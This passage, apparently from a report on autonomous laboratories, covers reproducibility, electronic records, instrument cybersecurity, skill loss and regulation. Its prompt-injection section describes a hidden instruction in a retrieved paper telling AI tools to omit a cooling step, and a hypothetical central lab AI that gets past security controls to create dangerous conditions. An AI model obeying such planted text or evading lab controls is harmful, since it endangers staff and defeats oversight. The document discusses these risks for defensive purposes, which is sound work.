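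Every failed run gets a label for the first event that stopped it, such as a bad proposal from the model, an invalid command, a device fault or a safety block. A separate label marks runs that nobody can reconstruct from the records. To test whether a run can be reconstructed, the laboratory would replay it through the software checks alone, in a simulation, and on real equipment. A person would have to approve any replay on real equipment, and only operations on a permitted list could run.

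Most of this system is still a design. The team has built the control software, connections to devices, and a database of commands, device events and raw messages. The database records when each entry arrived but does not yet link events to their causes. The team has not validated replay from start to finish, trained the model that would control the robots, or tested the system on different hardware. It also has no safety statistics. Anyone with administrator rights, including an intruder, could alter the database.

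### FAIR data and electronic-record rules

Under the 2016 FAIR principles, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Each dataset should have a permanent identifier and a searchable description. People and software should be able to retrieve it by a standard method, although the owner may require a login. It should use shared formats and vocabularies and come with a licence and a record of its provenance.

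Data can meet all these conditions and still be wrong. For example, the 88% yield from sample 212 would be wrong if the laboratory published it with the bottle's labelled concentration. Interoperability is also difficult. Standards such as SiLA 2 give instruments from different manufacturers a common command format, but *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* notes that many instruments still lack good descriptions of their data and that changing software versions make long-term maintenance harder.

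Laboratories that produce data for drug regulators must follow stricter rules on records. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires them to validate their systems, restrict access and keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show when an operator created, changed or deleted a record, without hiding the earlier version. An electronic signature must include the signer's name, the time of signing and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. The European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice has a similar annex on computerised systems.

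Inspectors often summarise what they expect of data with the acronym ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. An agent's actions are attributable only if the laboratory gives it its own account. Otherwise, its changes will appear under the name of whoever logged in. A notebook entry that a model writes the next morning is not contemporaneous, and a model's summary is not the original record. These rules do not normally apply to exploratory university research, but university laboratories could adopt the same practices.

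### One protocol in several laboratories

Repeatability means getting the same result with the same equipment in the same laboratory, and reproducibility means getting it elsewhere. Repeatability is much easier to test in an autonomous laboratory. For example, *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) repeated one gold-nanoparticle experiment on its own platform and got broadly consistent measurements, but left transfer to other hardware for future work.

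In *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability* (2024), Rauschen, Guy and colleagues wrote syntheses in χDL, a language that describes chemical operations without naming particular hardware, and exchanged the code between Glasgow and Vancouver. In one case, the Vancouver team made a boron-containing building block in 59% yield, and the Glasgow team got the same yield by running the code without changing the reaction conditions. Because the code specified exactly how the robot dried the solution, the Glasgow team noticed that one flask was wasting material. They replaced it with a cartridge, which raised the yield to 71%, and Vancouver then got 72% with the new version.

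Another synthesis gave less consistent yields at individual stages. The last two stages yielded 45% and 82% in Vancouver, but 88% and 47% in Glasgow after the team there had automated more of the work. The combined yields were similar, at 37% and 41%. Rauschen and colleagues attribute the differences to crystallization. A chemist can add just enough solvent to dissolve a solid, but the code needed a fixed volume, and too much solvent lowers the yield.

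The two teams worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a success by an unconnected laboratory. They also had to check the purity of their starting materials, which the code does not control. In biology, *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform* describes studies in which many laboratories used identical methods and got markedly different results. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries* reports that enzymes, reaction conditions and calibration still affect results even in automated facilities.

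Older protocols must be translated into code before a robot can run them. In *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, a large share of the procedures that software had translated into χDL code contained syntax errors or lacked steps, so the developers added more checks. Kumar and colleagues report that the improved system carried out six published syntheses on two robotic platforms.

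*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends that a second site run the workflow on reference samples and check that the results agree within a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the building block at 71% and 72% would pass, but another compound from the same project, which gave 78% in Glasgow and 72% in Vancouver, would fail.

### Eve's retest of cancer biology

In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) used the robot scientist Eve to check other people's results. Software searched 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extracted about 35,900 statements that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene. The researchers chose 74 of medical interest. Two teams, working months apart in the same laboratory, treated two lines of breast cancer cells with the drugs and measured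 gene activity. People did some of the steps by hand, and Eve did not choose the experiments.

| Result | Statements (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Significant change for at least one team in at least one cell line | 43 |
| Same direction as the paper, in the same cell line | 6 |
| Same direction as the paper, in a different cell line | 16 |

The paper adds the last two rows to get 22 confirmed statements, but one statement appears in both, so the number of distinct statements is 21, or 28%.

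The count of 43 is generous because each statement had up to four chances to pass, with two teams and two cell lines. At a 5% false-positive rate per test, up to 14 of the 74 would pass by chance even if none of the drugs had any effect. Only two of the 43 were significant for both teams. In one, the cancer drug vorinostat lowered the activity of CCND1, a gene involved in cell division, for both teams in both cell lines. In the other, the effect was the opposite of what the paper reported, though the paper had measured a variant of the gene's product.

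A statement that Eve did not confirm may still be true. Cell lines change as laboratories grow them. Eve also used only one concentration of each drug, and the effect of at least one drug reverses depending on the dose.

Testing the 74 statements took about 18 months. Roper and colleagues estimate that a more automated laboratory could test the rest in five years for about $10 million, or $278 per statement, though it would have to work about 145 times as fast. They compare this with a manual project that cost $52,574 per paper, but that project repeated each paper's main experiments, which is far more work than checking one statement.

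### When the model changes or disappears

Many agents use language models that run on a provider's servers. Kumar and colleagues warn that such a model can change while its product name stays the same. They recommend recording the exact model identifier, the date of access, the prompts, the system instructions and the settings.

When a provider retires a model, a laboratory with complete records can still send the recorded commands to the robot again, so other scientists can check the chemistry. However, nobody can test whether the agent would make the same decisions. For example, the AutoLabs comparison of 20 configurations used GPT-4o and o3-mini, and researchers can repeat it only while they have access to both. Safety tests of the old model are also weak evidence about its replacement, so a laboratory needs to repeat them before the new model controls any equipment.

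A laboratory can keep its language model from changing by using one with public weights and storing its own copy. In the AEGIS tests, a free model with public weights matched the best commercial one at finding errors in protocols, although the test had only 24 protocols. A fixed model can still give different answers to the same request, because language models usually choose words partly at random. Researchers therefore need to run each request several times and report how much the protocols vary. Laboratories that depend on a hosted model can send it the same test requests every week and compare the answers, which may reveal a change that the provider did not announce.

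## Cybersecurity of instruments and laboratory software

Complete records help only if nobody can secretly change them. Someone who takes over an instrument's computer can alter the stored data and often the experiment too.

### The laboratory network

| Part | What it does | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument computer | Runs the manufacturer's control software | An old operating system that nobody updates |
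| Scheduler | Assigns work to the machines | Can send commands to all of them |
| Data store | Holds protocols, readings and logs | Many people and programs can write to it |
| Vendor remote access | Lets the manufacturer diagnose faults | Opens a route that the laboratory may not monitor |
| Cloud interface | Takes orders from customers | Faces the internet |
| Language-model agent | Reads documents and sends commands | May obey instructions hidden in a document |

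Instrument computers tend to run outdated software because an update can break the control software or require the laboratory to recheck the instrument. A sequencer or plate reader may also outlast several versions of its operating system.

Engineers who run factories and power stations often describe their networks in layers, using the Purdue model. In a laboratory, level 0 would be the heater and thermometer, level 1 the controller that holds the temperature, level 2 the instrument's computer and level 3 the scheduler. Levels 4 and 5 are the office network, which connects to the internet. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other national agencies, uses this model. It places language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may analyse data exported from the equipment.

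An agent that runs experiments does not fit this scheme because it reads papers from the internet at the top and sets temperatures at the bottom. A single program therefore connects the least trusted part of the network to the heater.

### Theft, stoppage and quiet alteration

An intruder could steal unpublished results, a customer's recipes or people's DNA sequences. Theft injures nobody directly, but CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage.

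Attackers can also stop a laboratory, most often with ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. In June 2024, ransomware disabled the computer systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations. A 2019 attack on Eurofins, which tests forensic samples for British police, left a backlog of about 20,000 samples. Neither company was running an autonomous laboratory, where a sudden stop could also leave a reaction half finished with the heater holding its last setting. The equipment in such a laboratory therefore needs an interlock that works when every computer is down.

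Subtle tampering is harder to notice. An intruder could change a heater's calibration so that the controller reads 70 °C when the vial is at 80 °C. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, the mixture would give off heat twice as fast as the reviewer expected. The log would show 70 °C, and a safety gate that uses the same sensor would not detect the problem. A thermometer with no network connection would reveal the difference.

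An intruder who altered instrument readings could mislead an optimizer just as an accidental fault can. In the contact-angle campaign, a shifted light steered the search away from some of the best mixtures. If an intruder caused the same error, the laboratory would probably look for a broken instrument first.

### Security notices about DNA sequencers

The best public evidence on instrument security comes from DNA sequencers. Security specialists rate software flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 9 and above is critical. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much control it would give. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is or whether anyone would be hurt.

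| Date | Product | Severity | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Illumina Local Run Manager | 10.0 | Take control remotely |
| April 2023 | Illumina Universal Copy Service | 10.0 | Change settings, software or data |
| January 2025 | Illumina iSeq 100 firmware | Not given | Disable the sequencer or hide malicious code in it |
| October 2025 | Oxford Nanopore MinKNOW | Up to 8.6 | Watch or stop runs and redirect their data |

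The 2023 flaw affected software on about ten Illumina models, from small benchtop sequencers to the large NovaSeq 6000. According to CISA's *Illumina Universal Copy Service*, an intruder could take any action on the computer's operating system without logging in. Illumina itself reported the flaw, and CISA knew of no public tools for exploiting it. CISA's *Illumina Local Run Manager (Update A)* (2022) described an equally severe flaw in another Illumina program less than a year earlier.

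Some of these sequencers diagnose genetic conditions in patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting the Universal Copy Service Software May Present Risks* (2023) that an intruder could make them give wrong results or none. Illumina released a patch, and the FDA told laboratories to install it immediately. Laboratories with offline instruments had to ask the company for another way to install it. Keeping an instrument offline therefore protects it from intruders but can delay security updates.

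*Genetic Engineering Meets Reverse Engineering* (2025), by the security company Eclypsium, reports that Illumina's iSeq 100 DNA sequencer used a 2016 version of Windows and firmware from 2018, and that the usual protections against altered firmware were off. Firmware is the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. An intruder would first need access to the machine, as The Record's *DNA sequencer company notifying customers of vulnerabilities in popular device* also notes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Illumina has released a fix.

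Eclypsium tested only this model but suspects that others have similar problems, because the weakness came from a motherboard that another company supplied. Eclypsium sells tools for checking firmware, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Still, it argues persuasively that attackers who want a ransom are more likely to disable the sequencer than to forge a believable genetic result, because disabling it takes no expertise.

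Researchers at the University of Florida reported security flaws in MinKNOW, the program that controls Oxford Nanopore's sequencers. According to CISA's *Oxford Nanopore Technologies MinKNOW* (2025), older versions had remote access switched on by default. The company recommends a newer version and advises users to keep remote access off unless they need it. CISA scored one flaw at 7.8 on an older version of the severity scale, and NIST's *CVE-2025-54808 Detail* lists it at 7.3 on a newer one, so small differences between scores mean little.

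None of the notices on the 2023 and 2025 flaws reports an attack that used them. This is only mildly reassuring, since a laboratory might not notice an intruder who copied data or changed a setting. Other laboratory equipment may also have had less scrutiny than clinical sequencers, which are medical devices whose makers have to report problems to regulators. The maker of a research pipetting robot may have no such duty.

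Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case in which the US government alleged that it had sold federal agencies sequencers with security flaws from 2016 to 2023 and had falsely claimed that the software met security standards (Justice Department, *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). A former Illumina director had brought the case as a whistleblower. The settlement included no finding of liability.

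### Instructions hidden in data

King notes that self-driving laboratories increasingly use language-model agents as the interface to their software, documents and protocols. Those documents give attackers a new way into the laboratory's systems. A conventional program treats the text of a paper as data, but a language model receives both the paper and its user's request as text and may not reliably separate them. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes this blurred boundary between data and instructions as the essence of prompt injection. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the instruction arrives in material the agent retrieves, such as an email or a web page.

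Suppose a scientist asks an agent to find a better washing step, and one of the papers it retrieves contains an instruction, invisible on the printed page, for AI tools to leave out the cooling. If the agent follows it, the altered protocol comes from an authorised account and in the correct format. A firewall would not normally block it, because the agent has permission both to read papers and to write protocols. Supplier data sheets, sample names, error messages and customers' notes could also contain such instructions.

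*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that a recent large competition found models from different families vulnerable to prompt injection. The paper's own tests covered office work, banking, travel and workplace messaging, so they do not show how often an attack would succeed in a laboratory. A laboratory agent with few tools and a fixed set of documents should be harder to mislead than one that searches the web.

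The damage a misled agent can do depends on how many devices it controls. Incompatible interfaces used to limit the damage by accident, because a program written for one manufacturer's incubator could not operate another's robot arm. Cloud laboratories could concentrate control further. Tobias and Wahab describe a hypothetical service in which one central AI runs every customer's experiments. If that AI got past the laboratory's security controls, it could rewrite many customers' code to create dangerous conditions. They knew of no such public service in July 2025.

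### The Model Hardware Standard

The most prominent attempt at a shared interface is the Model Hardware Standard, which Anthropic began developing with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026.

Anthropic describes a common design for drivers, the software that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver uses the same simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. Users describe the device in ordinary language, either directly or by answering an agent's questions. They can include facts an agent could not learn from the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this information to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits will apply.

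The agent reads this file and then controls the device through the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect language models to tools), a command line or code. It can also combine commands for several devices in a script that runs without further decisions by the model. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked the effect with a camera and repeated this until it understood the system. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

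Scripts like this improve safety in one respect, because a person can review the script once and it will then run as written. But it may run too fast for the agent or a person to interrupt, so the device has to check every command against its limits.

At Carnegie Mellon University, one agent used the standard to run a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras through three computers with incompatible interfaces. Anthropic reports that the experiments ran about three times faster than before. A misled agent with the same access could misuse all of those devices.

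The safety limits in the reference file are the standard's main protection, and they come largely from what users enter. If someone types 180 °C instead of 80 °C, the driver may enforce the wrong limit. Anthropic's announcement does not explain who may edit the descriptions later, how a device verifies the sender of a command, or whether two agents can have different permissions. The standard also makes devices discoverable across networks, so intruders as well as agents can find them unless the laboratory restricts who can search.

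Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to explain to Claude that errors from foaming protein samples were physical failures, not software bugs. The MHS standard does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026), only a limited number of partners have access, and Anthropic will develop safety features with them before a wider release. Anthropic also plans to publish what it learns from the preview when it makes the standard open source.

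### Separating the network and limiting permissions

CISA recommends keeping control systems off the internet, behind firewalls and separate from business networks. Laboratories can go further by dividing their instruments into groups that cannot communicate with one another.

Suppose a laboratory has 25 instruments, each with a 2% chance a year that an intruder breaks into it directly. If every instrument can reach every other, one break-in exposes them all, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98<sup>25</sup>, or about 40% a year. If the instruments are split into five isolated groups of five, the chance that an intruder can reach any particular instrument falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10% a year. These figures assume that break-ins are independent and that the barriers between groups hold. An intruder who controls a scheduler that commands every group can get around the barriers,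 so the scheduler needs the strongest protection.

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access it needs.

| Account | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that reads papers | Search and summarise documents | Send commands to instruments |
| Agent that chooses experiments | Read results, request settings within approved ranges | Change the ranges, install software, delete data |
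| Scheduler | Start and stop approved runs | Edit protocols |
| Vendor's engineer | Diagnose one instrument at an agreed time | Reach other instruments |

Separating the agent that reads from the agent that commands helps protect against hidden instructions. If the reading agent can pass on only a temperature, a time and a reagent chosen from a list, a sentence in a paper cannot reach the instrument. The reading agent could still pass on a wrong temperature, so the controller has to check the values. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (2026) cites other research that also recommends a restricted set of actions and checks while the system runs.

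Permissions also need upkeep. A student's account, for example, should close when she leaves.

### Signed protocols and local limits

A digital signature can show whether anyone has changed a protocol since its approval. The reviewer's software combines the file with a secret key to produce the signature, and the instrument checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone changes 60 °C to 90 °C after signing, the check fails and the instrument will not run the protocol. The signature should also cover a run number and an expiry date, or an intruder could resend an old protocol that was safe only with last month's reagents.

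In a closed loop, the reviewer can sign the permitted ranges instead of every experiment, and the controller can check each new experiment against those ranges. The Toronto team raised an approved maximum from 20 injections to 30 by editing the record. This check would have rejected the new maximum until someone signed it.

A reviewer can sign an unsafe protocol, so a signature does not guarantee safety. Signatures also fail if an intruder controls the computer that checks them. A small separate controller could check them instead, but many existing instruments have no place to add one.

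The most important safety limits should be set in the equipment itself, where no remote command can change them. If a technician sets a heater's cut-out to 85 °C with a physical dial, an intruder who requests 200 °C gets 85 °C at most. However, different experiments need different limits, and staff who tire of adjusting the dial may leave it at the highest temperature any experiment requires, which gives little protection to the others.

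### Industrial security standards in a research laboratory

Industry has two widely used references for protecting equipment that controls physical processes. ISA/IEC 62443, an international series of standards, groups equipment into zones with similar security needs and sets controls on the connections between zones, called conduits. Its four security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources. NIST SP 800-82 is a free US government guide to securing the same kind of equipment.

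Zones suit laboratories well because a room of live cultures and a row of data-analysis computers need different protection. The security levels also help a laboratory spend less on securing a dye-mixing robot than on securing a reactor that handles hydrogen.

The parts about managing change suit laboratories less well. A chemical plant may run one process for years and can review every modification, whereas a research laboratory may change its protocol daily and borrow an instrument for a week. If every new protocol counted as a modification, a closed loop would have to stop for review after each round. A laboratory could instead require formal approval for changes to its limits, software versions and network connections, and treat experiments within those limits as normal operation.

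Staffing is also a problem. Factories often employ people who understand both the machines and the network, while a university's computing department may look after laptops and email but not incubators. A small laboratory without such specialists could still list every connected device, close unused remote access and keep offline copies of protocols and instrument settings. It should also practise restoring them, because untested copies may not work after a ransomware attack.

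## Loss of hands-on skill among scientists

Even a secure, well-instrumented laboratory needs people who can tell when an experiment has gone wrong. Scientists mostly learn this by doing experiments by hand, and automation takes away much of that practice.

### What bench skill consists of

Bench skill is partly dexterity, such as pipetting a few microlitres accurately, and partly the ability to notice when something looks, smells, sounds or feels wrong. In *Creativity in the BioFoundry*, Tian and Sterman (2026) interviewed nine people who build, run or use biofoundries, which are automated biology laboratories. One said he used to notice failures when he opened the incubator, because healthy yeast smelled of beer and unhealthy yeast smelled of garbage. He could also judge a purification from the colour and compactness of the cells in a centrifuge tube. A chemist may notice that a solution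 has darkened too early, that a stirrer is rattling, or that a solid is sticky when it should be crystalline.

Much hands-on skill is tacit knowledge, which people can use but find hard to put into words. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 12 laboratory and field scientists, describes physicists who handle delicate fuel capsules for nuclear fusion by feel. One participant in that field said there is often no clear right answer about whether a measurement is good enough. Protocols rarely contain such knowledge, so robots and language models usually cannot learn it by reading them.

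Practical experience also helps people recognise when a normal-looking log may be wrong. One of the biofoundry researchers used to heat plates of bacteria in a water bath. His robot puts the plate on a metal heater instead, which can leave a small gap between them. The log may then show 42 °C while the cells are cooler, and he said he would suspect the gap because he had done the step by hand. That fault only spoils an experiment, but poor contact between a vial and a temperature sensor could hide an overheating reaction. Checking discoveries depends on similar experience, as when outside chemists recognised known compounds among the materials the A-Lab had reported as new.

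Scientists cannot always smell a dangerous gas. Hydrogen has no odor, and high concentrations of hydrogen sulfide numb the sense of smell. Experience can also mislead, as the students' experience with small samples did at Texas Tech. Bench skill therefore supplements gas detectors and written limits but cannot replace them.

### Less practice as automation improves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the machine fails. But people who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it, so they are out of practice when they have to take over. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Ginkgo's co-founders want human scientists to oversee robotic versions of themselves. Future overseers may not learn their trade at the bench, as today's did.

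Suppose a laboratory does 5,000 runs a year and five people each handle an equal share of the faults. In the table below, the chance of mishandling a fault is an assumed value that rises as people get less practice.

| Fault rate | Faults a year | How often each person handles one | Assumed chance of mishandling it | Mishandled faults a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 50 | Every 5 weeks | 5% | 2.5 |
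| 1 in 1,000 runs | 5 | Once a year | 20% | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 0.5 | Once in 10 years | 50% | 0.25 |

In this example, better automation still reduces total harm. Loss of skill would cancel the benefit only if a tenfold drop in faults came with a tenfold rise in the chance of mishandling each one. However, the remaining faults are probably the hardest to handle, because developers fix the simple and common ones first.

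### What scientists in automated laboratories report

The direct evidence comes mainly from interviews, which can show how work has changed but do not measure skill. Several of Tian and Sterman's participants found faults harder to trace in a biofoundry. A remote user may see only a bad result days later, without seeing which step failed as someone at the bench would. Some participants feared that automation would produce "fragile scientists", who lack the intuition to spot a failure before it wastes a week of work.

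The way a biofoundry is organised can further reduce scientists' hands-on practice. One facility let only its core staff deal with faults, because a mistake could put expensive machines out of service for weeks. As a result, other users never learn to diagnose faults. A founder of a commercial biofoundry said that customers receive detailed logs, including pressure readings that would reveal a failing pipette, but tend to complain to their account manager instead of checking the logs. These accounts come from only nine people, mostly in the United States, so it is unclear how common any of this is.

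Douglas (2025) interviewed 18 researchers at Australia's national science agency for *Researchers' perceptions of automating scientific research* and analysed 16 of the interviews. The researchers valued automation for its speed and for removing tedious tasks, but were reluctant to automate data analysis. Douglas also discusses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's concern that errors become more likely when people do not understand the science they use. The interviews ended in May 2023, before most laboratories had tried language-model agents.

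*Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts in materials science, chemistry and computing at a 2024 workshop in Denver worried that automation could become a "closed box" for students. This was a prediction, and the loss of hands-on skill has probably not gone far in universities, since Hou and colleagues note that most academic laboratories still pipette by hand. A widely discussed 2024 preprint on AI in a materials research firm can't be used as evidence either way, because MIT announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data.

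### Measured skill loss in medicine and aviation

Other professions have better measurements of skill loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

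The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. The doctors may have been busier in the second period, for which the data include 1,382 examinations, with and without AI, compared with 795 for the first. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the second period's examinations with AI, also below the 28.4% from the first period. Lost skill alone would not easily explain that unless the AI made up for only part of the loss.

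Studies of airline pilots distinguish manual skill from diagnostic skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. The researchers could not randomly assign pilots to routes, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

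*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If the same holds in laboratories, a scientist might still pipette well after a year away from the bench but be slow to work out why a plate had failed.

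The doctors and pilots in these three studies had all learned their skills before automation reduced their practice. A student who starts in an automated laboratory may never learn hands-on skills, and none of the studies tested people who trained with automation from the start.

### The case for automating the work anyway

Much bench work teaches little after the first few months, and someone filling their thousandth plate may get tired and make mistakes. One biofoundry founder told Tian and Sterman that long training in manual work leads scientists to judge their worth by what they can do with their hands. He compared demands to preserve the old experience with expecting a car to feel like a horse. Chemistry World's *It's time to accept that digitalisation is changing laboratory work* also points out that work is a large part of many people's self-image, so some resistance to the change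 may have little to do with safety.

Scientists who work with automation also learn skills that improve safety. A biofoundry user has to decide everything in advance, while a chemist can adjust an experiment as it runs. One of Tian and Sterman's participants described having to imagine everything that could go wrong before submitting a run, which is close to a hazard review. Scientists also learn to read logs of things people cannot sense, such as the pressure inside each pipette. Sisson reports that the A-Lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so its staff see far more results and have more chances to learn what normal data look like.

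Remote laboratories let more people do experiments, and those who could not otherwise do them lose no bench skill by working remotely. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, argue that shared facilities and cheap open-source systems could serve researchers whose own institutions cannot afford the equipment. Tobias and Wahab add that automation may make research careers more accessible to people with physical disabilities.

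It is less certain that automation will give researchers more time. *Amphibious researchers*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, lists this among five promises that recur in policy documents and suppliers' descriptions. *The digitalisation paradox of everyday scientific labour* (Ribeiro, Meckin and colleagues, 2023), which used observation, interviews and a survey to study synthetic biology laboratories, found that routine work persisted in new forms, such as checking and standardising data and preparing, repairing and supervising robots. Repairing robots keeps people in practice at fixing machines, but not necessarily at recognising an unhealthy cell culture.

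### Effects on scientific jobs

Tobias and Wahab count about 48,000 chemists, materials scientists, microbiologists, biochemists and biophysicists in the US research-services industry in 2023. If autonomous laboratories replaced a quarter of them, about 12,000 people would lose their current jobs, a small number compared with the country's 2.9 million customer service representatives. The count excludes scientists and students at universities, who do much of the experimental work.

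The review found no evidence in recent studies that AI was broadly displacing people from highly skilled jobs, and it predicts new work in building and maintaining the systems. It reports King's view that for roughly the next ten years, autonomous laboratories will more likely multiply scientists' output than replace scientists. The review appeared in July 2025, so it cannot account for the language-model agents of 2026.

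Even without job losses, the work of junior researchers is likely to change most, because they do most of the repetitive tasks. They also most need the practice. Tobias and Wahab warn funders against paying for autonomous laboratories with money that would have supported students and trainees. This would save money at first but leave fewer people able to supervise the machines later.

### Proposed remedies

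The simplest remedy is to keep some manual work. At two of the biofoundries in Tian and Sterman's study, researchers first got a protocol working by hand and then translated it for the robot. They did this for engineering reasons, but it also gave them practice. Laboratories may drop this step as language models get better at writing robot code directly. They would then need to schedule manual work, for example by having each scientist run one standard experiment by hand every few months.

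Some users also do a trial run with food colouring, watch the robot's first movements, or do the same experiment by hand at the same time. Doing it by hand is especially useful for training because the scientist can connect what she sees at the bench with the entries in the log.

Apprenticeship is harder to preserve when nobody is working at the bench. Hou and colleagues found that junior scientists already struggled with unwritten practices when no mentor was nearby. One participant received comments on his devices a week after building them, when he had forgotten how he made them. The Denver workshop proposed documenting experts' knowledge before fully autonomous systems become widespread. Written records can help, but some of the laboratories in the study by Hou and colleagues had shelves of binders that people rarely read, and tacit knowledge is by definition hard to write down.

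Canty and colleagues propose a workforce with three roles. Developers build the systems and need expertise in the science and in automation. Technicians restock, repair and recalibrate them, and would train through short courses and certificates. Users choose hypotheses and supervise the learning from a distance. They would practise overseeing runs. Students could learn on cheap teaching robots, and the Denver workshop also recommended virtual laboratories.

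Under this division of labour, the technician is closest to the flask but needs less scientific knowledge than a developer, and the user may have only computational expertise. Unless a developer is on call, there may be nobody on duty with both the knowledge to recognise a dangerous reaction and the practical skill to deal with it.

Practice on staged faults would address this loss of skill most directly. The Livermore team staged faults to study the controls of its remote repair system, not to train people. The evidence from surgery is stronger. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Seymour and colleagues randomly assigned 16 trainee surgeons to receive simulator practice or only the usual training. In a real gallbladder operation, the simulator group made about one-sixth as many errors. However, the study did not test whether occasional practice maintains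 a skill once it is learned.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies in an autonomous laboratory. A trial could randomly assign staff to regular fault practice or none, then give everyone the same staged faults a year later. If staff who practised handled 80% of faults correctly and the others handled 60%, the trial would need about 80 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories have enough staff for that, so several would have to run the trial together, and Tian and Sterman count only about 40 biofoundries worldwide.

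## Regulation, standards and liability

Few if any countries have laws written specifically for autonomous laboratories. Rules on workplaces, machines, AI and defective products cover much of what happens in them, but each has gaps. The US federal rule on laboratory chemicals already requires some of the bench skill that automation erodes, since employers must train staff to detect a leak, including by a chemical's look or smell.

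### Workplace rules in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces a laboratory rule that, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), applies when staff use several chemicals or procedures, work with containers that one person can handle safely, and are not running a production process. Each employer must write a chemical hygiene plan covering procedures, protective equipment and training. The plan must also state which kinds of work need approval in advance, so it can make that approval a legal duty. But the employer decides what to include and only has to review the plan once a year, while an optimizer may change the recipe several times a day. A useful plan would therefore require approval before an experiment goes outside a stated range of temperatures and amounts.

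OSHA's rule *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* does little about fire and explosion. It defines a hazardous chemical as one that damages health or displaces oxygen, and requires little for explosives, flammable substances and compressed gases, which it classes separately as physical hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that Texas Tech and several other universities had modelled their safety programmes on this rule. Its *Texas Tech University Chemistry Lab Explosion* (2011) recommends that laboratories add programmes for physical hazards. Other OSHA rules on fire, electricity and machine guards still apply. Employers also have a general duty to remove recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure someone, but the danger of a compound that nobody has made before may not count as recognised.

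The laboratory rule also exempts work with no potential for employee exposure, such as using a sealed pregnancy-test kit. The operator of an enclosed robot might claim this exemption, but the claim would be weak if people refill its bottles and clean up its spills.

Chemical plants follow a much stricter rule. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators to record safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, have a team analyse the hazards, and review how any change affects safety before making it. All three requirements would suit an autonomous laboratory. But OSHA (1992) confirmed in a letter to the American Chemical Society that the rule does not apply to laboratories, which by its definition hold less than the rule's threshold quantities. The threshold for flammable gases is 10,000 pounds,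 or about 4.5 tonnes. If half the gas in the tank that exploded in Hawaii was hydrogen, the tank held about 20 grams of it, roughly 1/200,000 of the threshold.

A facility can stop counting as a laboratory if its work changes. OSHA (1991) explained in a letter that developing a new production process counts as laboratory work, but checking raw materials for an existing one does not. An autonomous laboratory that finds a good recipe and then starts making the product for sale would fall under the rules for industry.

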